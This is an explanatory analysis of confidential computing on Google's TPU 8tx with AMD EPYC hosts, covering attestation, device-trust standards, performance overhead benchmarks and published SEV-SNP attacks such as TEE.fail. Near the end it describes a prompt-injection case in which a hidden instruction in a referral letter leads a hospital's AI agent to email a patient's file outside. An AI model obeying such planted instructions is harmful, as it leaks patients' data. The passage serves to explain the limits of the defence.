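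Cloud operators also move running VMs between servers, for example during maintenance. With SEV-SNP, a separate confidential VM called the migration agent determines which servers a VM can move to. The report includes information about this agent because a bad one could send the VM and its weights to an unsafe machine. A cautious developer would withhold the key if it did not recognise the agent.

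All these checks cover only the host. The developer needs separate evidence about the TPU before the weights go there.

### What AMD and Google have confirmed for TPU 8tx

AMD says TPU 8tx uses Infinity Guard, according to Gibson. Infinity Guard is AMD's brand name for a group of security features in EPYC processors. These include SEV, as AIwire's *AMD Expands Confidential Computing Presence on Google Cloud* (2022) explains. A customer can't learn much from the name alone, since AMD (2024) notes in a brochure for Google Cloud customers that the features differ between processor generations and that the cloud provider or server maker has to enable them. EconoTimes's report on TPU 8tx mentions the same conditions.

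EPYC processors can also encrypt the entire memory with a single key, without SEV. This helps if someone steals the memory modules, but it does not stop the hypervisor from reading a customer's data.

AMD has been more specific about SEV. TechRadar and EconoTimes report that AMD said SEV works with TPU security features. TechRadar, EconoTimes and Gibson do not mention SEV-SNP, and Google Cloud's product page does not name any AMD security feature.

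TPU 8tx probably uses SEV-SNP anyway. AMD often uses "SEV" for the whole family. AMD also says that the system checks each accelerator's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. This closely matches Trusted I/O, which AMD's overview lists as new in the 5th Gen EPYC processors and *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes as an extension for VMs that already use SEV-SNP.

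Google has not always used the newest version of SEV that its processors support, which is a reason for some caution. In 2022, AMD announced confidential VMs on Google Cloud with 3rd Gen EPYC processors. Those processors support SEV-SNP, but AMD (2022) described the VMs' protection as SEV. Google Cloud published a blog post about SEV-SNP in 2023. It also refers simply to "AMD SEV" in its description of the confidential G4 machines, which combine Nvidia GPUs with the same EPYC generation as TPU 8tx.

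| Feature | What it adds | Status for TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|
| SEV | Encrypted memory with a key for each VM | Confirmed by AMD |
| SEV-ES | Encrypted registers | Not named, very likely |
| SEV-SNP | Protection against tampering, attestation at any time | Not named, very likely |
| Trusted I/O | Direct access to private memory for approved devices | Not named, but AMD describes a matching function |

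Google could settle the question by publishing a sample attestation report from a TPU 8tx host and the measurements customers should expect. A model developer would need both anyway to carry out the checks.

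## How the protection is extended to the TPU

The attestation report from an EPYC processor covers only the host, but the TPU does nearly all the computing on the hospital's data. Google therefore has to bring the TPU inside the boundary that AMD's hardware enforces around a confidential VM, even though that boundary is partly meant to keep devices out.

### The detour through unprotected memory

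Accelerators, network cards and disks normally read and write a server's memory directly, without involving the processor's cores. This is fast but dangerous for a confidential VM, because the hypervisor controls which devices the VM sees. An attacker could present a program that imitates a TPU, or plug in a modified card, and collect whatever the VM sends. SEV-SNP therefore limits ordinary devices to the VM's shared pages.

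The usual workaround is a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory where the VM puts data for the device to read. The hypervisor can read this area too, so the VM must first encrypt the data with a key it shares with the accelerator. To load the hospital's model this way, a processor core reads some of the weights from private memory, encrypts them and writes the result to the buffer. The TPU then copies the encrypted weights over PCIe, decrypts them and stores them in HBM.

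With direct access, the host's memory supplies each byte once. With a bounce buffer, a core reads the byte and writes an encrypted copy, which the TPU then reads. Loading 216 GB of weights therefore causes 648 GB of memory traffic. Encryption can take even longer than the extra copying. If one core encrypts 4 GB per second, a figure assumed for illustration, it needs 54 seconds for the weights, while the PCIe link could carry them in 3.4 seconds. Sixteen cores could match the link's speed, but they would have no time for other work while the model loads.

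Encryption barely delays a doctor's question, since one core would take 6 microseconds to encrypt the 24 kilobytes of token numbers for a long patient history. An agent is more likely to be slowed. If the operator has moved the agent's 10 GB key-value cache to the host's memory, bringing it back takes 2.5 seconds with one core handling the encryption, compared with 0.16 seconds over the unencrypted link.

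### AMD's account of TPU 8tx

According to TechRadar's summary of AMD's statement, SEV works with the TPU to extend the protected environment to the accelerators. The system gives each accelerator direct access to protected memory only after checking its identity and security configuration. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU computes.

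"Direct access" is the most informative part, because a TPU with direct access to private memory does not need a bounce buffer. AMD's promise to encrypt data in transit does not rule out a buffer, since the data in the buffer is encrypted too. Google Cloud also promises encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU in its confidential G4 machines, but that alone does not show which method they use.

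According to EconoTimes, AMD also lists security features in the TPU as part of the protection. TPU 8tx contains no new accelerator chip, so either the 8t chip that Google presented in April already had the necessary circuits, or Google has added a separate security chip between the TPU and the host. AMD's wording fits the first explanation better. If there is a separate chip, its connection to the TPU would need its own protection.

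Customers cannot test any of this yet. Google's documentation says TPUs cannot currently be attached to Confidential VMs, as TechRadar noted six days after the announcement. The documentation presumably describes the TPUs customers can rent today, and Google will have to update it before TPU 8tx launches.

### The standards that fit this description

TechRadar, EconoTimes and Gibson do not name a protocol in their accounts of AMD's statement, but three published standards and AMD's technology for using them closely match the description. The TPU 8tx design probably uses them, although neither Google nor AMD has confirmed this.

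| Standard | What it does | Matching part of AMD's account |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | Identifies a device and its firmware | Check of identity and configuration |
| IDE | Encrypts the PCIe link | Encryption in transit |
| TDISP | Locks a device's settings and assigns it to a VM | Access only after the check |
| SEV-TIO | Lets an approved device use a VM's private memory | Direct access to protected memory |

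SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) comes from the industry group DMTF. A device that supports it contains a private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. The host sends the device a random number, and the device signs it with the private key. A program that imitates a TPU cannot sign the number because it lacks the key, and an attacker cannot reuse an old signature because the number is different each time.

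The device also sends signed measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The settings matter as much as the identity because a genuine TPU with its debugging port switched on might let a technician read the hospital's data from the chip. On an EPYC host, the AMD security processor would conduct this exchange. The messages pass through the hypervisor, which can block them. Once the two ends have set up an encrypted session, the hypervisor cannot read the messages or alter them without being detected.

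IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) comes from PCI-SIG, the group that maintains PCIe. The ports at both ends of the link encrypt and decrypt the data in hardware, so the cores do not have to. The receiver can detect whether someone has changed, deleted, repeated or reordered the packets. The address and size of each transfer remain readable, so a technician with a probe on the link could still estimate the length of a prompt. PCI-SIG made IDE optional, so the TPU 8t may not support it even though the chip has a PCIe Gen5 interface.

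TDISP, also from PCI-SIG, sets the order of events when a VM receives a device:

1. The security processor instructs the TPU to lock its security settings.
2. The TPU returns a report on the locked settings.
3. The VM compares this report, the certificate and the measurements with what it is willing to accept.
4. If the VM approves, the TPU starts working and may access private memory.

The lock prevents an attacker from switching on the debugging port after the check. If someone changes a locked setting, the TPU must enter an error state, in which it stops accessing the VM's memory and keeps the VM's data from leaking. The VM would then have to repeat the procedure before using the TPU again.

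AMD's implementation for EPYC is called SEV-TIO, or Trusted I/O. Once the VM has accepted a TPU, the processor associates the TPU's memory requests with that VM. It checks each request against the table of page owners, so the hospital's TPU cannot read another customer's pages. The memory controller decrypts the data with the VM's key, and the PCIe port encrypts it again with the link's key. The data is briefly unencrypted between these steps, but only inside the EPYC processor. SEV-TIO also stops the hypervisor from redirecting the commands that the VM sends to the TPU.

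The host's side of the link very likely uses the standards, because AMD built the EPYC processor's route into private memory around TDISP. Google designs both its TPUs and its servers and could have invented its own protocol, but using it on the host would have required changes to AMD's firmware and perhaps its hardware. Google could still use a private protocol on the TPU's side, with a separate security chip translating between it and the standards.

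### Who certifies the TPU

AMD certifies the key in each EPYC processor. As the TPU's maker, Google would presumably certify the TPU's key. Google already has a suitable component for servers, the Titan chip, which Google Cloud describes as the hardware root of trust for its infrastructure. Whether Titan helps identify the TPUs is unknown.

A customer who wants protection from Google must still trust Google to certify the TPU. If Google keeps its signing keys away from the people who run the data centres, a dishonest administrator could not pass off a fake TPU as a real one. But Google as a company could certify a TPU with a back door, and every check would succeed. An outside audit of the TPU's firmware would help, as would a public log of every version that Google signs, because Google could then not give one customer a special version without leaving a record.

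The developer who licenses a model to the hospital may not have to examine each TPU. The software in the VM can contain a list of acceptable TPU firmware and refuse any TPU running something else. AMD's attestation report lets the developer confirm that the VM is running this software, so the developer can release the key to the weights and leave the TPU check to the VM. The list is the weak point because somebody has to keep it up to date.

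Vertebrae processes confidential work discussions on Google's G4 machines. Its chief executive, Andy Qin, told Google Cloud that the company needs "hardware-signed attestation that both CPU and GPU" are running in a protected environment. Buyers of TPU 8tx will probably ask for the same attestation for the CPU and TPU.

### A prompt's journey to the TPU and back

Suppose a doctor uses a tablet to ask whether a new drug is safe for a patient. The hospital runs its model in a confidential VM on TPU 8tx, and Google uses the standards described above. The table shows who might try to read the question at each stage.

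| Where the question is | Who might try to read it | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| On its way to the data centre | Internet providers, Google's network staff | HTTPS encryption |
| On a shared page in the host's memory | The hypervisor | HTTPS encryption |
| On a private page in the host's memory | The hypervisor, Google's administrators, a thief with the memory modules | Encryption with the VM's key |
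| Inside the EPYC processor | The hypervisor, other VMs | Isolation; the data is unencrypted |
| On the PCIe link | A technician with a probe | IDE encryption |
| In the TPU and its HBM | Host software, other customers, a technician | "Hardware isolation"; encryption of HBM unknown |
| On links between TPUs | Other TPUs, a technician with access to the cables | Unknown |

The answer returns by the same route. If the model has to look up the patient's other medicines before answering, the VM needs a separate encrypted connection to the hospital's database. That database may be on an ordinary server, where none of these protections apply.

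The first row depends on where the HTTPS connection ends. Many cloud services decrypt incoming requests in a load balancer, a server that distributes them among other machines. If the hospital used a load balancer that Google runs outside the confidential VM, Google could read the question before it reached the protected memory. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep the HTTPS key inside the VM. Ideally, the tablet would also check the VM's attestation report before sending anything, or rely on a hospital server that has checked it.

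Google has already built a complete path of this kind for its own models. InfoQ's *Private AI Compute Enables Google Inference with Hardware Isolation* (2025) describes a service that processes requests with Google's Gemini models while trying to keep users' data private. According to The Hacker News (2025), the service's safeguards include encryption between the user's device and the server, memory encryption, and limits on hardware devices' access to memory. Relays run by other companies also hide the origin of each request. The hospital has less use for these relays because Google knows who is renting the machines, but they could hide which clinic or doctor is sending a request.

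Google runs the Private AI Compute service with its own software. A hospital using TPU 8tx would bring its own model and probably its own application, so it would not automatically get Google's safeguards at the user's end along with the hardware.

### Encryption and isolation on the TPU

Encryption makes data useless to an attacker who doesn't have the key. Isolation keeps attackers away from the data, but one who gets past it can read everything. Isolation is the only practical choice inside the TPU's arithmetic units, because they have to multiply unencrypted numbers. However, Google could encrypt the data in the HBM and decrypt it each time the TPU reads it, as EPYC does with the host's memory.

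The published wording does not settle whether the TPU's HBM is encrypted. AMD writes "hardware isolation", Tom's Hardware writes "hardware-isolated", and 박 refers to hardware-level protection during computation. Lohmeyer, in the statement that Gibson reproduces, promises "silicon-level data protection". All of these could describe a TPU with unencrypted HBM. AMD switches from encryption to isolation when describing the TPU, which suggests that the HBM is unencrypted, though a press release is weak evidence for such a detail.

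There are good engineering reasons to leave the HBM unencrypted. The encryption circuits would have to handle 6,528 GB per second, about 50 times as much as the PCIe link carries in both directions combined. They would take up space on the chip, use power and add a small delay to each read. Since TPU 8tx uses the 8t's silicon, Google would also have had to include them in a chip that it designed mainly for large-scale training. HBM is harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it sits in the same package as the processor, so a thief cannot simply unplug it. Nvidia's H100 GPU blocks outside access to its HBM in confidential mode but does not encrypt it.

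Without encryption, the isolation has to cover every route into the HBM. The host's software can normally read an accelerator's memory over PCIe, and so can some other devices. Debugging ports and the small controllers that monitor a server's temperature and power may offer further routes. In Private AI Compute, Google allows no shell access on the TPU platform, so administrators cannot log in and type commands there. This closes one route, but by itself it is a rule enforced by software that Google can change. For TPU 8tx, "hardware-enforced" should mean that circuits block these routes even if somebody replaces the host's software.

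The TPU also has to erase its memory between customers. Otherwise, if the hospital's VM stops and another company rents the same TPU a minute later, the patient data could still be in the HBM. Overwriting all 216 GB at full speed takes only about 0.03 seconds, but it is difficult to make sure that this happens every time, including after a crash.

The risk from unencrypted HBM depends on who has access to the machine. Lohmeyer argued that the technology reduces the risk of operators with physical access reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings, according to the Taiwanese outlet INSIDE, which TechRadar cites. Isolation could support that modest claim. A technician who can only open the server and probe the PCIe link would get nothing useful, but a well-equipped laboratory that can open the chip package might get more.

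The copper and optical links between TPUs are easier to reach than HBM, and they carry the intermediate results that the chips exchange. Those results are long lists of numbers, but researchers have shown that they can often reconstruct a prompt from a model's internal values.

AMD's promise of encryption in transit might not cover the links between Google's TPUs. EconoTimes describes it as applying to data moving between the CPU and the accelerator, and 박 likewise mentions data on its way to the TPU. AMD does not make the links between TPUs, so it may have left them for Google to describe. Encrypting them is technically possible, as Nvidia has done with the links between its Blackwell GPUs. If Google has not encrypted its links, a technician with access to the cables would be a more realistic threat than a laboratory that opens chip packages.

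### Verifying a whole group of TPUs

Google rents out TPUs in slices, which Google Cloud defines as smaller, dedicated subsets of a pod. Suppose the hospital's model needs a slice of 64 TPUs and each host serves four, though Google has not published the actual ratio. The slice then has 16 hosts, each with its own confidential VM, so someone has to check 16 EPYC processors and 64 TPUs.

The number of checks is manageable. Each VM could check its own four TPUs, and one VM could act as the leader and check the other 15 VMs. The leader would then report to the hospital, which would only have to verify the leader and trust its approved software to check the rest. A computer can verify 80 sets of signatures in well under a second, although starting up and locking the devices could take longer.

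It is harder to make sure that these 64 TPUs are connected only to each other. A signed report can show that a chip is genuine, but not what it is connected to. If an attacker replaced one of the 64 with a compromised chip, that chip would receive about a 64th of the weights and, in a mixture-of-experts model, intermediate data from almost every user over time.

Encrypted links would largely solve this problem. The leader could give the link keys only to TPUs that had passed the check, so any other chip on the network would receive data it could not read. Without encryption, the TPUs would have to lock their routing settings and report which neighbours they are connected to, and the hospital would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the cables. Google has not explained which approach it uses, or whether customers will get one combined report or a separate one for each device.

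The group can also change while the model is running. A TPU 8i pod contains more chips than are active at once, so Google can presumably bring in a spare when one fails. If TPU 8tx works the same way, the spare has to pass every check before it receives any weights. Checking only when the hospital first starts its model would not be enough for a service that runs for months.

### Other missing details

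Google Cloud's product page does not describe the security design of TPU 8tx. Apart from the encryption of HBM and the links between TPUs, a careful customer would want answers on several points:

- **Approved firmware.** Customers need the expected measurements for each version of the TPU's firmware. They also need advance notice of updates, because a VM with an old list would refuse a TPU with new firmware and the hospital's service would stop.
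- **Direct storage access.** If TPU 8tx keeps TPUDirect Storage, which bypasses the host, and the hospital's files are encrypted, the TPU would need the key to decrypt them, or another trusted device would have to do it on the way. Google could also switch the function off in confidential mode, at the cost of slower loading.
- **Sharing.** TDISP allows one device to serve several VMs through separate interfaces. If Google used this to divide a TPU among customers, their data would be in the same HBM, and the TPU would have to keep them apart.
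- **Repairs.** When a TPU fails, Google's engineers need error logs to find out why. A copy of the chip's memory would be useful to them, but it could contain patient records. Google would have to limit what a failing TPU can report, which may make some faults harder to diagnose.

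## What the protection costs and what it leaves exposed

Google says the protection on TPU 8tx has a near-zero performance penalty, but it has not published the test behind that claim. Nobody outside the company has published a measurement either, since customers cannot rent the system yet. A fair test would run the same machine with the protection on and off. Comparing TPU 8tx with TPU 8t would not work, because the Boardfly network's shorter paths could hide a slowdown caused by encryption.

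Google used the same words when it introduced its first Confidential VMs on 2nd Gen EPYC processors, promising "a near zero performance penalty", according to AnandTech's *Google's new Confidential Virtual Machines on 2nd Gen AMD EPYC*. Neither those machines nor the later ones AMD tested had an accelerator. In tests of the same machine series with 3rd Gen processors, AMD (2024) measured a performance loss of about 8% for the database MySQL and 7% for the web server NGINX. For the 4th generation, AMD reports losses of 1% to 5% on four workloads, but says its charts show some of the best results.

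### Measurements on confidential Nvidia GPUs

The confidential Nvidia GPUs that cloud customers can already rent are the best available stand-in for TPU 8tx. Most of the published tests use host processors from Intel, whose counterpart to SEV-SNP is called TDX. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100. The loss shrank as they processed more requests together or used longer prompts. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

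A test on Google's cloud found larger losses. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a machine with one H100 and ran two models on it. With the protection on, Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820. These are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% of normal speed. The paper reports them as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential speed.

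The same paper reports that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. That result is of little use for predicting delays on a well-run service, because the test overloaded the GPU. The researchers sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, and their timings imply answers of about 1,000 tokens. The GPU needed to produce about 10,000 tokens per second to keep up, but it produced about a seventh of that. Even without protection, the average user waited more than four minutes for the first token, nearly all of it in a queue.

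A second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, is more useful for planning. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. Without protection, throughput kept rising up to 40 requests, where it reached 1.01 per second, so the protection reduced the machine's capacity by 17%.

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only the confidentiality settings between runs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which gives them a reason to prefer low overhead figures, but they also published the configurations that performed badly.

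| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 new requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 new requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, 32 requests at once | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
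| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, long answers | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, short answers | 14.4% |

To serve as many users as 64 unprotected chips, a hospital would need 65 protected chips at a loss of 1.5%, 78 at 17.5% and 105 at 39%. A loss as large as 39% would make confidential computing hard to justify for many buyers.

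### Why the losses range from 1% to 39%

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Programs slow down when data or commands move between components, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens.

The first crossing is between the host and the GPU. Encrypting this channel adds about 12 microseconds to every command the host sends. A common way of running Qwen3.5-9B sends about 185 commands for each round of tokens. In Asad and Grunseid's test with eight simultaneous requests, the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally takes 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. If a program bundles all the commands of a round into one, the delay occurs only once per round. In a simplified test program, bundling cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

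Returning results to the host can cause an even larger slowdown. Normally the GPU starts the next round while the host is still copying the last tokens. On the B200, confidential mode forces the standard software to wait for the copy, which is why Qwen3-8B lost up to 39%. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated this loss by moving the copying to a separate worker thread. A customer could therefore see a loss of 1% or 39% on the same GPU, depending on the version of the serving software.

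The links between GPUs are harder to fix with software. Encrypting them reduces their bandwidth by 10% to 18% and raises the delay of a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The GPUs exchange much more data while reading the prompt than while writing the answer. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its performance when its answers were 256 tokens, and about 3% with answers of 2,048 tokens. With prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 2,048, the loss was too small to measure. A hospital that uses a model to assign a billing code to each letter would therefore lose more performance than one that uses it to write long case summaries.

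Training doesn't generate long answers that would make the overhead a smaller share of the running time. Asad and Grunseid's training runs on eight GPUs lost 10% to 12% of their speed in a 16-bit format and 19% in an 8-bit format. The 8-bit format speeds up the arithmetic, but in this test it left the encrypted traffic unchanged, so that traffic took up a larger share of the time.

Agents can also slow down if the operator moves their key-value caches to the host's memory. The encrypted link between host and B200 carried about 10 GB per second, and adding processor threads did not make it faster. At that speed, bringing back a 10 GB cache takes a second. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep these caches on the GPU.

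### How far the results carry over to a TPU

Replacing Intel's host protection with AMD's should make little difference. Chrapek and colleagues note that the two work similarly and have shown similar performance losses in benchmarks. The machine most similar to TPU 8tx is Google's confidential G4, which combines 5th Gen EPYC hosts with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Google Cloud. Benchmarking G4 would eliminate the difference in hosts, but it would still test GPUs rather than TPUs.

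TPU 8tx probably has an advantage on the link to the host. The Nvidia systems in these tests copy data through bounce buffers, and Asad and Grunseid expect the TDISP standard to remove that step. AMD describes TPU 8tx as having direct access to protected memory, which suggests that Google has already removed it. Google's compiler also turns a whole model into one program, so the host sends few commands per token. If one command adds 12 microseconds to a two-millisecond round, the round takes 0.6% longer.

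Encrypting the links between TPUs could add much more delay. In the earlier example of a model with 60 layers, the chips exchange data 120 times per token. If encryption added 10.8 microseconds to each exchange, as it does on the B200, a 1,000-token answer would take 1.3 seconds longer, while Boardfly's shorter paths save only about half a second. With that delay, Google would have trouble advertising both lower latency and a near-zero penalty, so it has either built much faster encryption into the links or left them unencrypted. The performance claim is weak evidence for the second possibility, since the 8t chip was designed before the confidential system was announced.

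A penalty below 3% is therefore plausible for a model that stays loaded and generates long answers. A penalty that low would be surprising for training on many TPUs if the links were encrypted. Buyers should ask Google for the penalty in both cases, along with the answer lengths and number of simultaneous requests in the test.

### Whom the hardware is meant to stop

A threat model is a list of the attackers a system is designed to resist and the abilities they are assumed to have. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as malicious, so its threat model includes a Google administrator with full rights over the host and another customer who has broken out of a virtual machine. Neither should be able to read the hospital's memory or change it unnoticed.

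AMD's 2020 white paper also lists attacks that SEV-SNP does not cover. The most important are attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory while the machine is running, which AMD considered very complex and thought required considerable local access and resources. A thief who removes the memory modules from a server gets only encrypted data, but the threat model excludes someone who attaches a device to the modules and leaves the server running.

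The protection also does not cover many side channels, which reveal information through a program's behaviour, such as how long it takes or which parts of a shared cache it uses. An administrator could not read a doctor's question this way but might learn when the hospital is busy or, in bad cases, recover a key from poorly written encryption software. For this reason, Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling tools in confidential mode, which also makes slow programs harder to diagnose.

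AMD's threat model covers only the EPYC processor, and Google has not published one for the TPU.

### Published attacks since late 2024

Researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP in the past two years. The table lists six of the main attacks.

| Attack | Access needed | 5th Gen EPYC | AMD's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Brief access to the memory modules, or administrator rights if the modules are unlocked | Not on AMD's list of affected processors | Firmware update |
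| EntrySign (February 2025) | Administrator rights on the host | Affected | Microcode and firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | A device attached to DDR4 memory | The device does not fit, because 5th Gen uses DDR5 | Outside the threat model |
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Control of the hypervisor | Affected | Firmware update |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A device attached to DDR5 memory | Affected | Outside the threat model, no fix planned |
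| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host | Affected | Microcode update |

EntrySign, RMPocalypse and StackWarp need no physical access, so they are attacks that SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. Google's security researchers found EntrySign, a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. It allowed an administrator to load unauthorised microcode, which could undermine every protection built on top of it. AMD first listed older generations as affected and added the 5th in April 2025.

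RMPocalypse, from ETH Zurich, targets the table of page owners. The processor did not fully protect this table while setting it up, so a malicious hypervisor could corrupt it. The attacker could then read a VM's memory or make a tampered VM pass attestation. StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA, lets a malicious host interfere with a program running inside a VM. The researchers used it to recover a private key and get past a password check. It works only if two threads share a processor core, and AMD rated it low severity.

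AMD has issued fixes for all three, and a system that launches in 2027 should include them from the start. A customer can confirm this from the firmware versions listed in the attestation report. But AMD learned of these flaws from outside researchers, and an attacker could find the next one first. The developer who licenses a model to the hospital should set a minimum firmware version, raise it after each fix and refuse to release keys to any server below that minimum.

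### Attacks on the memory

The physical attacks are more troubling for TPU 8tx because AMD does not intend to stop all of them. They have also become cheap. Researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham carried out the BadRAM attack with about $10 of equipment. They made a memory module report a false size, which gave the processor an incorrect map of where its data was. This let them defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering and fake an attestation report. AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules when the server starts.

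Battering RAM showed the limits of that fix. A team including some of the same researchers built a device, for about $50, that sits between the processor and a memory module. It behaves normally during the startup check and redirects data afterward. The published version works only with DDR4, an older type of memory, so it cannot attack a TPU 8tx host. The researchers warned that the underlying weakness also exists with DDR5, though a DDR5 device would be harder to build.

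A month later, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that does work with DDR5. The team used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted data that passes between the processor and its memory. EPYC always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team was able to recover signing keys from an SEV-SNP-protected VM by looking for repetitions.

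The 5th Gen EPYC has an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a VM's memory. It did not help against TEE.fail, because the device used in that attack reads the data outside the processor. A remedy would be to encrypt the data differently each time the processor writes it. The processor would have to track a changing value for every small block of memory, which takes up space, slows access and is hard to add with a firmware update.

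On Intel servers, TEE.fail also extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with these keys could make a program appear to run on a protected Nvidia GPU when it did not. TPU 8tx customers also have to know that the attested processor and the attested TPU are in the same machine. If the two reports are not securely linked, an attacker could combine a report from a genuine TPU with a compromised host elsewhere.

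Host memory is an attractive target because the short key that decrypts the developer's weights passes through it. An attacker with that key could decrypt the whole model without accessing the TPU or its HBM. TEE.fail demonstrated the theft of signing keys on AMD processors, and the decryption key could be at similar risk.

### TPUs in other people's buildings

Physical attacks matter less in Google's own data centres, where guards, cameras and background checks limit who can reach a server. An attacker would have to open the machine, attach a device to its memory and leave it running without anyone noticing. A corrupt technician could do this, but it would be risky.

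Google is now putting TPUs in customers' own data centres, which it does not guard. Vahdat lists this as the most recent use of TPUs, and Google's offer to selected customers extends it to TPU 8tx. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that Google's chips were starting to become a commercial hardware business.

Oracle will also offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, Hale reported in October in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026). The companies have not said which models Oracle will offer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), so TPU 8tx may not be among them.

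The risk depends on who owns the secret and who owns the building:

| Secret | Location | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's records | Google's data centre | Google's technicians |
| The hospital's records | The hospital's own data centre | The hospital's staff |
| The hospital's records | Another cloud company's data centre | That company's technicians |
| A developer's model | The hospital's own data centre | The hospital's staff |

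The last case is the hardest to protect. The hospital's staff can work on the server at any hour, and nobody from the developer or Google is there to watch. The model may also be very valuable. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that training and fine-tuning a large model costs tens of millions of dollars. The TEE.fail equipment costs less than $1,000. A hospital is unlikely to steal its supplier's model, but one dishonest employee could, and some customers will be competitors or foreign governments.

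Google's Mark Lohmeyer argues, according to TechRadar, that people with physical access are less likely to get at sensitive data on such a system, even outside Google's buildings. The attacks do not refute this. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy a VM's memory with a few commands. On TPU 8tx, the administrator would need special equipment, considerable skill and time alone with the machine, so most people who might be tempted would fail.

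But lowering the risk protects data much less than keeping it private from whoever runs the machine. The TEE.fail attack works on the processor generation in TPU 8tx, and AMD says it will not fix the flaw. If a valuable model runs in a building that the model's owner does not control, the hardware is therefore only one of several barriers needed against theft, and the owner still needs locks and people to watch the server.

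Google could add some of these measures itself. It could ship TPU 8tx in sealed cabinets that shut down and erase their keys when opened, or require two people to be present for repairs. Each EPYC chip signs its attestation reports with its own key, so the developer could also keep a list of processors in known, guarded locations and refuse all others, even genuine ones. This would also limit the damage if someone extracted a key from a chip elsewhere. Google has not said which of these measures it will offer.

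### What no hardware protection covers

Confidential computing keeps outsiders out of a program's memory but doesn't control what the program does. Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent access to its patient database and email. A referral letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's file to an outside address, and the agent obeys. Every part of TPU 8tx still works correctly. The data stays encrypted in memory, the attestation report is accurate, and the file leaves through a connection the hospital had approved.

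Ordinary software bugs also remain a risk, because SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine, including an operating system with millions of lines of code. Chrapek and colleagues point out that, with Intel's similar design, customers have to trust all of it and encrypt the disk themselves. An attacker can still get in if the hospital's web application shows one patient's results to another, or if an employee chooses a weak password.

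A model can also reveal its training data in its answers. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records and lets the public ask it questions, a persistent user can sometimes extract names and medical histories. To prevent this, the hospital has to remove such details before training or restrict who may use the model.

The protection does not affect whether an answer is right. A model that recommends a dangerous dose will recommend the same dose in a confidential VM. The error may be harder to catch there, because the isolation that keeps Google from reading the hospital's prompts also keeps it from noticing harmful answers or misuse. The hospital would have to do that monitoring itself, inside the protected environment, and decide who can read the logs.

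## Why Google used EPYC instead of Axion

TechRadar notes that Google has not directly said why it gave TPU 8tx an AMD host. AMD's account is mostly praise for EPYC. Dan McNamara, who heads AMD's compute business, cites performance, memory bandwidth, input and output, and "years of engineering collaboration" with cloud providers, according to Gibson. But Axion already does the ordinary work of a host in TPU 8t and 8i, so none of this explains why Google replaced it. The reason has to be inferred from indirect evidence, such as Google's documentation, the features of the processors and Google's earlier confidential services.

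A good explanation also has to cover why Google did not choose Intel, whose processors offer similar protection and run the same x86 software, or Venice, the EPYC generation after Turin.

### What Google gave up

Google unveiled Axion in April 2024 and started renting it out that October in its C4A machines. These have up to 72 cores, or 96 in a version without a hypervisor, according to an article Arm contributed to The Next Platform (2026). Each core runs one thread (a sequence of instructions) at a time, while an EPYC core can run two. Arm calls this a security advantage because programs never share a core. The StackWarp attack on EPYC supports this claim, since it works only when two threads share a core. Google therefore had no general security reason to avoid Axion.

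In April, Google said it moved to Axion partly because Axion prepares data quickly and partly to save energy. Vahdat wrote that owning both parts allows savings that "simply cannot be achieved when the host and chip are designed independently". AMD designed the TPU 8tx's host processor independently of Google's chip, so by Google's argument the system wastes some energy.

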